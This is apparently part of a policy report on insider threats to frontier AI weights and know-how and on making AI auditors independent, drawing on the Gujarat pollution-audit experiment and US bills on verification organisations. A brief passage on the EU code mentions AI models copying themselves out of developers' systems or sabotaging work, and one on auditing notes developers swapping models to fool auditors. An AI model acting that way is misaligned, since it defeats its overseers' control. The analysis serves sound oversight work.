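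Code signing still depends on trusting the people who approve the code, because a corrupt insider would try to get bad code signed. At SL4, RAND therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours before any change to the code that controls access to the weights. This prevents an attacker who has taken over two employees' accounts from proposing and approving a change while everyone else is asleep. RAND also calls for guards and locks that no one person or pair can get past without further approval, so at this level it plans for two colluding insiders.

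SL5 adds physical protection for staff who handle sensitive material, which could help against the kind of coercion used on the Northern Bank managers, whose families were held hostage. It also limits data leaving the isolated network to 50 gigabytes a month, not counting weights sealed inside special hardware. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

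### The 2026 draft standard for SL5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have begun turning the top level, SL5, into detailed controls. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose acknowledged contributors include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The first draft, version 0.1, came out in March 2026 and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

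The weights would sit in "enclaves" inside a network with no outside connection. Nobody could write and run code interactively there, because every program would first need testing and a cryptographic signature. Physical limits on bandwidth would prevent anyone from sending the weights out even if other defences failed. Existing chips don't meet the draft's requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, memory protection still depends partly on a separate processor. Commercial designs also assume that nobody will physically attack the hardware.

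The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary employees up to the custodians of the weights. People at the third level would report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth would also give notice of travel, and custodians would accept restrictions after leaving the company. Only custodians could enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Any operation on the weights would need two approvals, at least one of them from a custodian.

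The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is looser than RAND's SL3 in one respect. It would rescreen custodians every 13 months, while RAND suggested extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights. Continuous monitoring between screenings may make up for the longer interval.

A bigger weakness, which Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge, is that a private company cannot vet people as a government can. They propose a substitute called a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long questionnaire for American security clearances, which asks about finances and foreign contacts, among other things. Collecting these forms is itself risky, because a developer that keeps them on all its staff will have a record of who is in debt and who has relatives abroad, which hackers could steal. RAND's list of past attacks includes the theft of tens of millions of SF-86 records from the US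 government's personnel office by hackers based in China, who got in with a subcontractor's stolen credential.

The draft also lets the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager certify its facilities, but leaves open whether this provides real assurance. It would probably provide little against an order from the developer's leadership.

### Knowledge that fits into a conversation

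The ideas behind a model can take up far less space than its weights, which are a large file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended RAND's scale to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. From 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a rival who stole two years' worth of ideas would need only an eighth as much computing power to get the same result.

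An employee can give away an idea in conversation without copying a file, so requiring two people to approve each copy doesn't prevent this kind of leak. A recorder in a meeting room, like the one in the OpenAI case, could also capture the idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways in which ideas can leak, some of which involve no spying, such as an employee talking too freely at a conference. The people they consulted rated human intelligence and weaknesses in a company's own staffing and procedures as highly feasible routes even for the least capable attackers.

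One proposal's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. It sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice, and the third adds formal classification of information and an insider-threat programme. The top two could require isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

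Compartments can weaken oversight, a drawback that the case for security tends to omit. An employee who sees only one part of a project may not realise that a test result is missing from the final report, or that a training run has a hidden purpose. This leaves fewer people who understand enough of the project to blow the whistle. Giving an internal auditor access to every compartment would partly solve this, but it would also make the auditor an excellent target for recruitment.

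### What developers promise

A developer can aim for security close to SL3 without covering the most dangerous insiders, as Anthropic does in its main safety document, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's ASL-3 standard is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended the standard to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it covers, defining them as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Eight days later, Anthropic first applied the standard, to Claude Opus 4.

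The standard already excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, including by compromising its staff. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase such programmes' ability to do harm. This reasoning makes sense for a state with its own weapons laboratories, but it applies poorly to employees, because an angry engineer could post the weights online, where the novices whom ASL-3 is meant to stop could download them.

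Ryan Greenblatt, whose tests of AI reviewers came up earlier, objected at the time that Anthropic called the change minor without explaining what "systems that process model weights" covers. If the phrase covers any system that lets staff work with the weights outside a locked-down interface, the exclusion could apply to a large share of the company.

Anthropic does have controls on these employees. When it activated ASL-3, it announced more than 100 security measures, including two-person authorisation for access to the weights and limits on outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold them. The exclusion means only that Anthropic does not promise that these measures would stop a well-placed insider.

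Anthropic issued version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that the policy's thresholds now include AI systems with high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. This addition addresses models that misbehave on their own rather than corrupt employees.

OpenAI's wording is broader. Its Preparedness Framework, which Delaney and colleagues quote, requires safeguards to be robust to malicious actors "either internal or external". This does not distinguish a curious contractor from an engineer recruited by a foreign state, though the engineer is far harder to stop.

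Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale directly. Version 3.0, from September 2025, recommends security in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. Since SL2 excludes insiders by definition, a developer could meet the recommendation for a model that helps with bioweapons without any defence designed against its own staff. Google may well do more in practice.

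### Which level developers meet now

No leading developer seems to publish an independent assessment of its security level, or even how many of its employees can copy the weights. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at leading developers falls short of SL5, and that on the present path they will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research. *AI 2027* (2025), a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, put its fictional leading American developer at SL2 in early 2026, working towards SL3.

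That guess fits the public evidence. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes some of the people SL3 is supposed to cover. The complaints about wide internal access at OpenAI also fit, though they concerned code and research documents, not weights. The leading developers probably meet SL2 and a good part of SL3, with protection against insiders among the main gaps. Some may have improved a great deal since then without announcing it.

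### The EU code and a confidential annex

On paper, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more of the developers who sign it. They must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. An appendix requires them to protect against insider threats, among them models that copy themselves out of the developer's systems or sabotage work. The measures it lists include background checks on people who could read or alter unreleased weights. Signatories must also describe all their security measures to the European AI Office.

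The code does not limit how many people have access or say how capable an insider the measures must stop. A company could therefore comply by checking its engineers' backgrounds while conceding that a determined engineer would get past its measures. Background checks at hiring would also miss anyone who became a threat later.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make developers assess catastrophic risks from the models they use internally and report on them, normally every three months. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the safeguards. Delaney and colleagues propose a common format for these reports, including a confidential annex on insiders for the regulator. It would cover:

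- how many people have each level of access, and how the company monitors them
- how it vets staff, what security violations it has recorded and what its insider-risk programme has found
- how much more harm an insider could do with an internal model than with a public one

The last item matters because developers often keep versions of their models without the usual safety filters. An employee with access to one could misuse it without stealing anything.

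Delaney and colleagues want this part kept confidential because a public account of a company's defences would help a malicious insider get round them. They acknowledge that such reporting goes beyond what developers do now. Their case for secrecy is good, but the annexes would give one regulator's office a description of every leading developer's defences and the gaps in them. A spy might find it easier to recruit one official there than an employee at each company. Confidentiality also prevents employees from noticing if an annex is false, so the regulator would need to check some of it directly. It could start with the list of people who can copy the weights, which an inspector can compare with the system's actual permissions.

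### The cost of strict controls

The main objection to these measures is that they would slow research and drive good people away. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would damage productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, warn that overly strict requirements could hold back innovation, shut out small firms and harm American competitiveness.

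These security measures would also hinder some safety work. Researchers who study what happens inside a model often use software that reads the weights freely, and RAND notes that much of the current software would not meet SL3. Monitoring would also affect staff. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether intensive monitoring is feasible under the privacy laws of California, where several leading developers are based. They also have not settled how to screen non-US citizens. None of these groups measured how many researchers would leave because of such measures.

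Government help could make vetting more reliable. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers more access to official vetting programmes, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes personnel security in a proposed national effort to reach the top level. Government involvement in vetting would also give the state influence over who may work on advanced AI, which is a serious drawback if those employees are expected to report misconduct involving the government.

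The objection is much weaker at the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that ISL1 and ISL2 impose little burden and that developers can probably start on ISL3 today. For SL3 for weights, RAND would have at least 5% of a large company's staff work on security, or 250 people at a company of 5,000, but several of the level's measures against insiders impose very little burden. If most researchers can do their jobs through a restricted interface, removing their ability to copy the weights does not hinder their work. The 24-hour delay, which RAND places at SL4, affects only code that few people need to change. A developer could adopt both measures within months, long before it had built an isolated data centre or decided whether it needs one.

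## A field experiment on auditors paid by the factories they audit

Protecting the weights doesn't stop an auditor from depending on the developer for business. The best evidence on how to reduce that dependence comes from factories in western India. In 2009, four economists and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, a state environmental regulator, began a two-year experiment that changed who chose and paid the auditors at about half of 473 factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that auditors gave far fewer false readings under the new system, and that the dirtiest factories cut their pollution.

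### How a factory bought a clean report

Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections were not enforcing pollution limits. Each factory with a high potential to pollute had to hire an audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent its report to the factory and the Board.

The scheme's rules included safeguards. The Board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Proposals for AI auditing include similar measures. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), for example, suggests an oversight board that could make auditors rotate and could discipline those who break its standards.

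The safeguards did not work, and regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers beforehand that the audit reports were unreliable. The Board barely reviewed the reports, and industry groups went to court to have the scheme abolished, arguing that the Board never followed up.

Auditors also charged too little to take all the measurements. Factories paid an average of $480 for an audit (at about 50 rupees to the dollar), and some people said a report could be bought for $200. Properly auditing a textile factory, the most common kind in the sample, cost about $800.

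The bribery condition introduced earlier includes the client's gain from a false report (G), the chance of discovery (q) and the auditor's reward for honestly reporting a problem (R). It leaves out the cost of taking readings, which an auditor saves by inventing them. This saving lowers the smallest bribe the auditor will accept. In Gujarat that bribe seems to have been below zero, since the factory paid less for a false report than it would have paid for an honest one.

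### Four changes to the auditor's incentives

The researchers put 233 factories into the new system and left 240 in the old one, choosing at random.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory in the new system, so the factory could no longer look for a firm with a reputation for leniency or dismiss one that reported a violation. In the algebra, R had been negative because an auditor who reported honestly could lose a client. Random assignment brought R closer to zero.

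**Central payment.** Auditors received a flat $900 per audit from a fund the researchers had raised. The fee did not depend on the findings, and it covered the cost of real measurements with a small margin. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly added about $520 to an auditor's costs, while the fee was only about $420 above the old average. An auditor who cared only about this year's profit would still have earned more by taking the higher fee and inventing the numbers.

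**Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges visited without warning and repeated a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The colleges were certified to audit a different class of factory, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked. The back-checks raised q. If an auditor invents ten readings and each has a 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one is checked is 89%. A mismatch does not prove fraud, because pollution varies from day to day, but an auditor will find it hard to explain readings that are nearly always too low.

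**Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900. This made R positive for an auditor with a violation to report. The pay scheme gave auditors no reason to invent violations, because a false accusation would differ from the back-check just as a false approval would.

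None of the four changes altered G. What a factory gained from a false report still depended on how severely the Board punished pollution.

### How much the auditors had been lying

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories in the old system, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. Auditors in the old system reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and droplets that come out of boiler chimneys, but the back-checks found that 59% were over the limit.

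| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings within the limit in audits compared with back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | about 5 points |

The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit and the back-checks didn't, so the auditors seem to have been writing down numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Honest readings could also cluster there if factories cleaned up exactly as much as the law requires, or if officials had set the limit at a level most factories already met. In either case, the back-checks would have clustered there too.

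The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the particulate readings show that some false reporting remained. Of the 34 audit firms active in the second year, 15 worked under both systems, and these firms reported higher pollution at the factories they audited under the new rules. Better auditors joining the new system therefore cannot explain the improvement.

### What happened to the pollution

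About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. It averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' research network, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

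The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. This fits the way the Board used its powers, which gave factories slightly over the limit little reason to change even when audits were honest. The Board threatened closure or cut off a factory's electricity in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of cases where they found pollution above ten times the limit.

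The pollution result is less certain than the reporting result. It depends partly on extremely high readings from a few factories in the old system, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if those readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping them because these factories had records of violations. Also, about 30% of the factories submitted no audit report in a given year, under either system. These may have included the dirtiest factories, and the choice of auditor makes no difference to a factory that skips its audit.

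### One package, with two partial exceptions

The new system introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together at every factory, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. With fewer than 500 factories, the researchers could not have tested each measure separately.

Accuracy pay is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. The old system had no such jump. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not assign them to auditors at random, so something else that changed at the same time could be responsible.

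The evidence on back-checks is more limited. After an unexpected back-check at one factory in the old system, audit firms reported more accurately at other factories in that system, presumably because they now thought they might be caught.

Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think that each part of the reform depends on the others. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with occasional back-checks. An auditor chosen at random by the regulator still cannot take measurements if the fee doesn't cover their cost. And if nobody checks the work, auditors can keep a higher fee or pass some of it back to the client.

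More checking can also achieve little by itself. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an overlapping experiment that doubled government inspections at some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The researchers suspect the random visits were badly targeted, since many went to factories that were not extreme polluters.

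### After the experiment

Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed amount. J-PAL doesn't mention back-checks or paying auditors for accuracy in its account of the statewide reform.

India's national audit office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, later reviewed audit reports from 26 large industrial sites for 2017 to 2019. It found, in *Other important issues*, that the air measurements in these reports did not match the Board's own inspections or the continuous monitors on chimneys. Most of the reports lacked a calculation of total emissions, which the Board had not asked the auditors for, and none of the reports were public. The audit office concluded that "the very purpose" of the scheme "is defeated".

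This does not show that the auditors had gone back to lying. The sites included power stations and refineries, unlike the mostly textile factories in the experiment, and measurements taken on different days can differ without anyone lying. But the Board needed a way to investigate such mismatches, and back-checks would have provided one. The Board had also become much weaker. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the Board's 728 posts, although the number of industrial sites the Board oversaw had more than tripled since 2008.

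Gujarat may also have been unusually ready for reform. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, credits broad agreement, even among factories and auditors, that the old system had failed, as well as a history of courts supervising pollution control. An AI developer that is happy with its auditor would be less cooperative.

Other Indian regulators have adopted parts of the package. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) decided to choose auditors at random and pay them itself for one category of factory, but it exempted those factories from its own routine inspections if they submit these audits. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) now requires random assignment of environmental auditors nationwide and has left fees to later guidelines.

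### Choosing auditors by lot in Italy and by regulator in South Korea

A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of how auditors are chosen. Italian mayors used to choose the accountants who checked their town's budget. In 2011, a reform replaced this with a random draw, starting in each town when its current auditor's term ended. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares towns that changed early with those that changed later. The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to under 1%, and the share with the same surname as a local politician fell from 7% to 1%.

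Towns' budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly because they collected more property tax. The improvement was larger in towns where there had been more signs that auditors were too close to the mayor. So random selection can help without Gujarat's other measures, though the reform also set minimum experience requirements and brought many new auditors into the pool. Large municipalities regained the power to appoint the head of their audit committee in December 2019, which partly reversed the reform.

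South Korea's experience is more mixed. Since 2019, a listed company has chosen its own auditor for six years, and then the regulator appoints one for three. Kim and Kim find that these appointments are associated with better financial reporting, which they infer mainly from companies smoothing their earnings less. A Korean study of the scheme's first three years, *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, finds that audit quality fell on average after the regulator stepped in, but rose where the previous auditor had been in place for six years or more.

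One possible explanation is that a newly appointed auditor is independent but does not yet know the company. In a later version of Vannutelli's study, the Italian reform worked better with more expert auditors, which points to a similar trade-off. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's books takes time. AI developers would be such clients, since a new auditor might need months to understand how a developer trains and tests its models.

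### What a back-check of an AI evaluation would require

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) warns that AI developers can shop for lenient auditors. Gujarat's factories did much the same, and a regulator could copy the remedies fairly directly. *Outsider Oversight* favours having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) also recommends auditors whom the developer has not selected. Random assignment is less useful when few firms qualify. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but if only four could audit a leading AI model, a developer could stay on good terms with all of them.

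Back-checks are much harder to copy. An engineer can go back to the same chimney with the same instrument, but a second team checking an AI evaluation would need several things that developers do not routinely provide:

- **The same model.** The developer would have to keep a frozen copy of exactly what the auditor tested, including the system prompt, safety filters and tools. A digital fingerprint taken during the audit would show whether anyone had changed it. The team should also test the version customers use, or it will miss a swap that fooled the auditor.
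- **The same test.** The auditor would have to hand over the tasks, the scoring rules, the number of attempts and any special prompting. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* notes that standards are unclear and that auditors apply custom-made tools inconsistently across developers.
- **Access without advance warning.** A developer that hosts the model can see who is testing it and might change how it responds. The second team would need standing access to a secure copy, and a confidentiality agreement that lets it report mismatches to the regulator.
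- **Independence from the auditor.** The second team should not compete with the auditor or hope to work for the developer. A government laboratory might qualify. The regulator would also need to rotate the people involved, since Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

Even then, chance would cause some mismatches. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task 30% of the time, and the auditor and the second team each run the task 200 times. In about one case in 20, two honestly reported results will differ by more than nine percentage points. An auditor could therefore subtract five points to bring the model down to a 25% limit, and a single back-check would probably not expose it. With 2,000 runs each, that nine-point margin shrinks to about three points.

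In Gujarat the researchers had over 13,000 audit readings, so a habit of understating results showed up clearly even though individual measurements were noisy. A few AI developers with a few audits a year will not produce enough readings to reveal such a pattern for a long time, so each back-check would have to be precise enough to be useful by itself.

The stakes are also higher in AI auditing. In Gujarat, the best and worst rates of accuracy pay differed by $350, more than a third of the average fee. In the earlier invented AI example, with a 5% chance of discovery, removing the auditor's temptation took a reward of $35 million. No likely accuracy bonus would come near that, so a regulator would have to rely mostly on raising the chance of discovery.

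Much of an AI audit produces no measurement that can be checked. Auditors may have to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, or whether its staff tried hard enough to find a dangerous ability. Honest experts will sometimes disagree on these questions, and a regulator cannot treat disagreement as a sign of corruption until it knows how often honest experts disagree. It could find out by occasionally having two teams assess the same evidence separately. Paying auditors for accuracy would be a mistake here, because it would reward them for predicting what the second team will think.

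Narrower questions would help, and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* recommends giving audits precise goals to make their results clearer. But a developer with influence over the questions could steer them away from its worst problems.

A regulator could also test the auditor directly. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which whoever hired the monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. For AI, the regulator could arrange for the auditor to receive a model with a known hidden flaw. An auditor who had agreed to approve everything, or had skipped the difficult tests, would fail to report it. But the developer's engineers would probably have to build the flawed model, and any one of them could warn the auditor.

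## Independent verification organisations chosen and paid by AI developers

Auditors in Gujarat became far more honest once factories could no longer choose or pay them. The leading American model for checking AI developers mostly lets the developers choose and pay whoever checks them. Under this model, the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to judge whether developers achieve them. Each developer then hires and pays an IVO, but the IVO can earn these fees only while it keeps its licence.

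The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea of independent verification organisations (IVOs) to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who compares it to bank supervision. The non-profit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. In 2026 California and Connecticut passed laws on IVOs, and a bill in Congress would make the largest developers hire one.

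### The case for private verifiers

Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand advanced AI less well than the companies building it, and that a rule fixing today's tests in law may be out of date before it takes effect. They say a private verifier can hire specialists and replace an obsolete test within weeks. Verifiers competing for business also have a reason to develop better tests than their rivals. If one becomes lax, the government can put it out of business by revoking its licence.

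The other option is to let developers judge themselves. A 2026 article in Fortune complains that the organisations building the models also decide what counts as passing. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter should be three separate parties, which applies separation of duties to a whole industry. Fathom also wants IVOs to test the models with their own tools, because a weaker audit would only confirm that a developer had followed its own written procedures.

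Most of this is persuasive, but the argument from competition is the weakest part because it depends on why developers buy certification. They buy voluntary certification to impress customers, who may learn which verifiers are strict. If the law requires certification, a developer needs only a pass, so a lenient verifier becomes attractive. Fathom wants participation to be compulsory where the danger is catastrophic, which means competition between verifiers would help least with the models that most need checking. Fathom concedes that a competitive market fits the voluntary tier more naturally.

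### Two checks in the FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would create two outside checks, and the developer would hire the checker for each.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered (totals over three years) | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI |
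| Question for the checker | Has the developer followed its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| Federal licence | Not required | Required |
| Financial interest between developer and checker | Banned | Left to regulations |
| Fee that depends on the result | Banned | Left to regulations |
| First recipient of the report | The developer | The developer and the government at the same time |

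The bill itself has less detailed conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs, although they carry out the more demanding check. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write regulations on IVOs' conflicts of interest and sources of funding. An applicant for a licence would have to demonstrate "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", even though its clients would all be AI companies. The regulations could define this independence strictly, for instance by limiting how much income an IVO takes from one developer, or so loosely that every applicant qualifies.

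The bill sets a vague standard for IVOs to apply. Catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, must be mitigated enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh them. Each IVO proposes its own tests and measures in a plan, which the Under Secretary must approve before granting a licence. This keeps the tests flexible, as Hadfield and Ball intended, but it also makes corruption harder to detect. Unlike a factory's emissions, which can be measured against a limit, the balance of a model's benefits and risks is a matter of judgement. If a bribed IVO writes that the benefits outweigh the risks, an investigator will struggle to distinguish that from an honest opinion.

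Some of the bill's other provisions are well designed. The IVO must send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the developer cannot demand changes to the finished report before the government reads it. If a developer fired its IVO over an unfavourable report, the regulator would already have the report. The developer must also give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the IVO must describe any significant limits on that access.

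The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out not to be adequately safe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This exception also encourages candour, because an IVO that is unsure about a model can protect its licence by putting its doubts in writing.

The Under Secretary may also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. This is the closest thing in the bill to Gujarat's back-checks, but the bill doesn't require these assessments to be regular or random. It also doesn't require a different IVO to carry them out, even though an IVO that repeats its own work will usually confirm its original findings.

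### What the bill leaves out

The bill does not mention bribery of an IVO's staff, job offers from the developer or secret side agreements. It does not require IVOs to rotate between developers, and it does not stop a developer from replacing an IVO that it finds too strict. General criminal law on fraud and bribery would still apply, and the regulations might cover job offers. The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission. But its fines of up to $1 million a day apply only to developers, so the main penalty it provides for an IVO that breaks this rule is the loss of its licence.

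An IVO would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models it had assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a model that a bribed IVO had approved destroyed $20 billion of property without injuring anyone, the owners could not sue the IVO.

This immunity has a reasonable motive, since few firms would agree to assess a model if one honest mistake could bankrupt them. But it also makes bribery cheaper. In the earlier invented example, discovery would cost the auditor $100 million, and a corrupt deal became unprofitable once the chance of discovery reached about 17%. If immunity cuts the auditor's loss to $20 million, roughly what a small firm's licence might be worth, the chance of discovery has to reach about 23% to make the deal unprofitable.

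The bill also increases the developer's gain from a false report. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model. This power is valuable for public safety, but because an honest finding could shut down a product worth billions, the developer would be willing to pay more for the IVO's silence.

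The July bill has no equivalent of the whistleblower protections in the discussion draft it replaced. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released that draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), in June. It combined verification with whistleblower protections, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, places in section 113. Under the July bill, any member of the public, presumably including an employee, could confidentially report a critical safety incident such as the theft of model weights. But the Under Secretary would have to review only the reports that come from developers, and nothing in the bill would stop a developer from firing an employee who reported an incident.

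The bill also leaves a gap in record-keeping. It would require developers and IVOs to keep the material supporting each assessment for five years. That would preserve what the IVO saw, but not a bad test result that an employee deleted before the IVO arrived. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight starts too late without records made at the time of the events.

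A single official, an Under Secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, would license every IVO, approve its methods, and decide whether to recheck its work. A developer with enough political influence might therefore find it easier to influence the Under Secretary than to bribe several verifiers, and pressure from the official's superiors could compromise the whole system at once. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on licences, but their advice would not be binding. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report each year on whether IVOs were independent. These reports would provide a useful outside view, but they would cover the market as a whole and would rarely expose a single corrupt assessment.

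The FRONTIER Act's prospects are unclear. LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), listed the bill in September as awaiting action in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of them had reached the House floor. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

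### How many clients a licence is worth

The threat of losing its licence is supposed to outweigh a verifier's temptation to please a client, but whether this works depends heavily on how many clients the verifier has.

Suppose each client brings an IVO the same profit, and an IVO that reports a serious problem has a 50% chance of losing that client. If the IVO hides the problem and the government finds out, it loses its licence and therefore all its clients. An IVO that cares only about money will then report honestly if the chance of discovery is greater than 50% divided by its number of clients.

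| Equal-sized clients | Chance of discovery needed to make honesty pay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 5% |

A reputation for honesty can be worth a lot to an accounting firm with hundreds of clients, partly because the firm has so much business to lose. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would have far fewer clients. Few companies meet the bill's thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, so if there were three or four IVOs, each might have only two or three such clients. Licensing more IVOs would give developers more choice but leave each IVO with fewer clients, and so with less business to lose.

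The calculation leaves out the auditors' honesty and any criminal penalty. It also assumes that an honest report puts the contract at risk. Random assignment by the regulator or payment from a central fund, which worked in Gujarat, would directly reduce that risk. According to Fathom, Anthropic's policy proposal includes pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, while OpenAI's would have developers hire their own auditors. The FRONTIER Act is closer to OpenAI's proposal on this point, although it adds a federal licence.

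### California's law and its ban on job talks

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, although the Institute for Law and AI describes the bill as having failed. It had appeared to fail when a Senate committee held it back in May 2025. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, revived it in January 2026, and the Assembly passed it by 67 votes to 6 in August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

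The bill has changed a great deal since its 2025 version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses. Under that version, the state attorney general would have designated private certifiers, and a developer with a certificate would have had immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by the certified model. This immunity would have greatly increased what a developer could gain by bribing a certifier for a clean report.

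According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the enacted law creates a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, which will designate IVOs to assess plans for reducing AI risks. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier 2026 version lists the commission's members as two representatives of businesses that develop or deploy AI, representatives of academia, civil society and workers, and the president of the state accountancy board. The two industry members could not control such a commission alone, but they might learn early which verifiers the commission had concerns about.

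Most of California's rules against corrupting verifiers are in a companion law, AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state's Government Operations Agency must set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", meaning an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. That definition seems broad enough to include much of an IVO's work.

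According to CalMatters, a registered auditor may not negotiate for or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit. Auditors must also turn down work if they have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. This broader ban would presumably cover bribes and secret side agreements. An audit firm may not retaliate against an employee for protected whistleblowing. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the matter to the attorney general.

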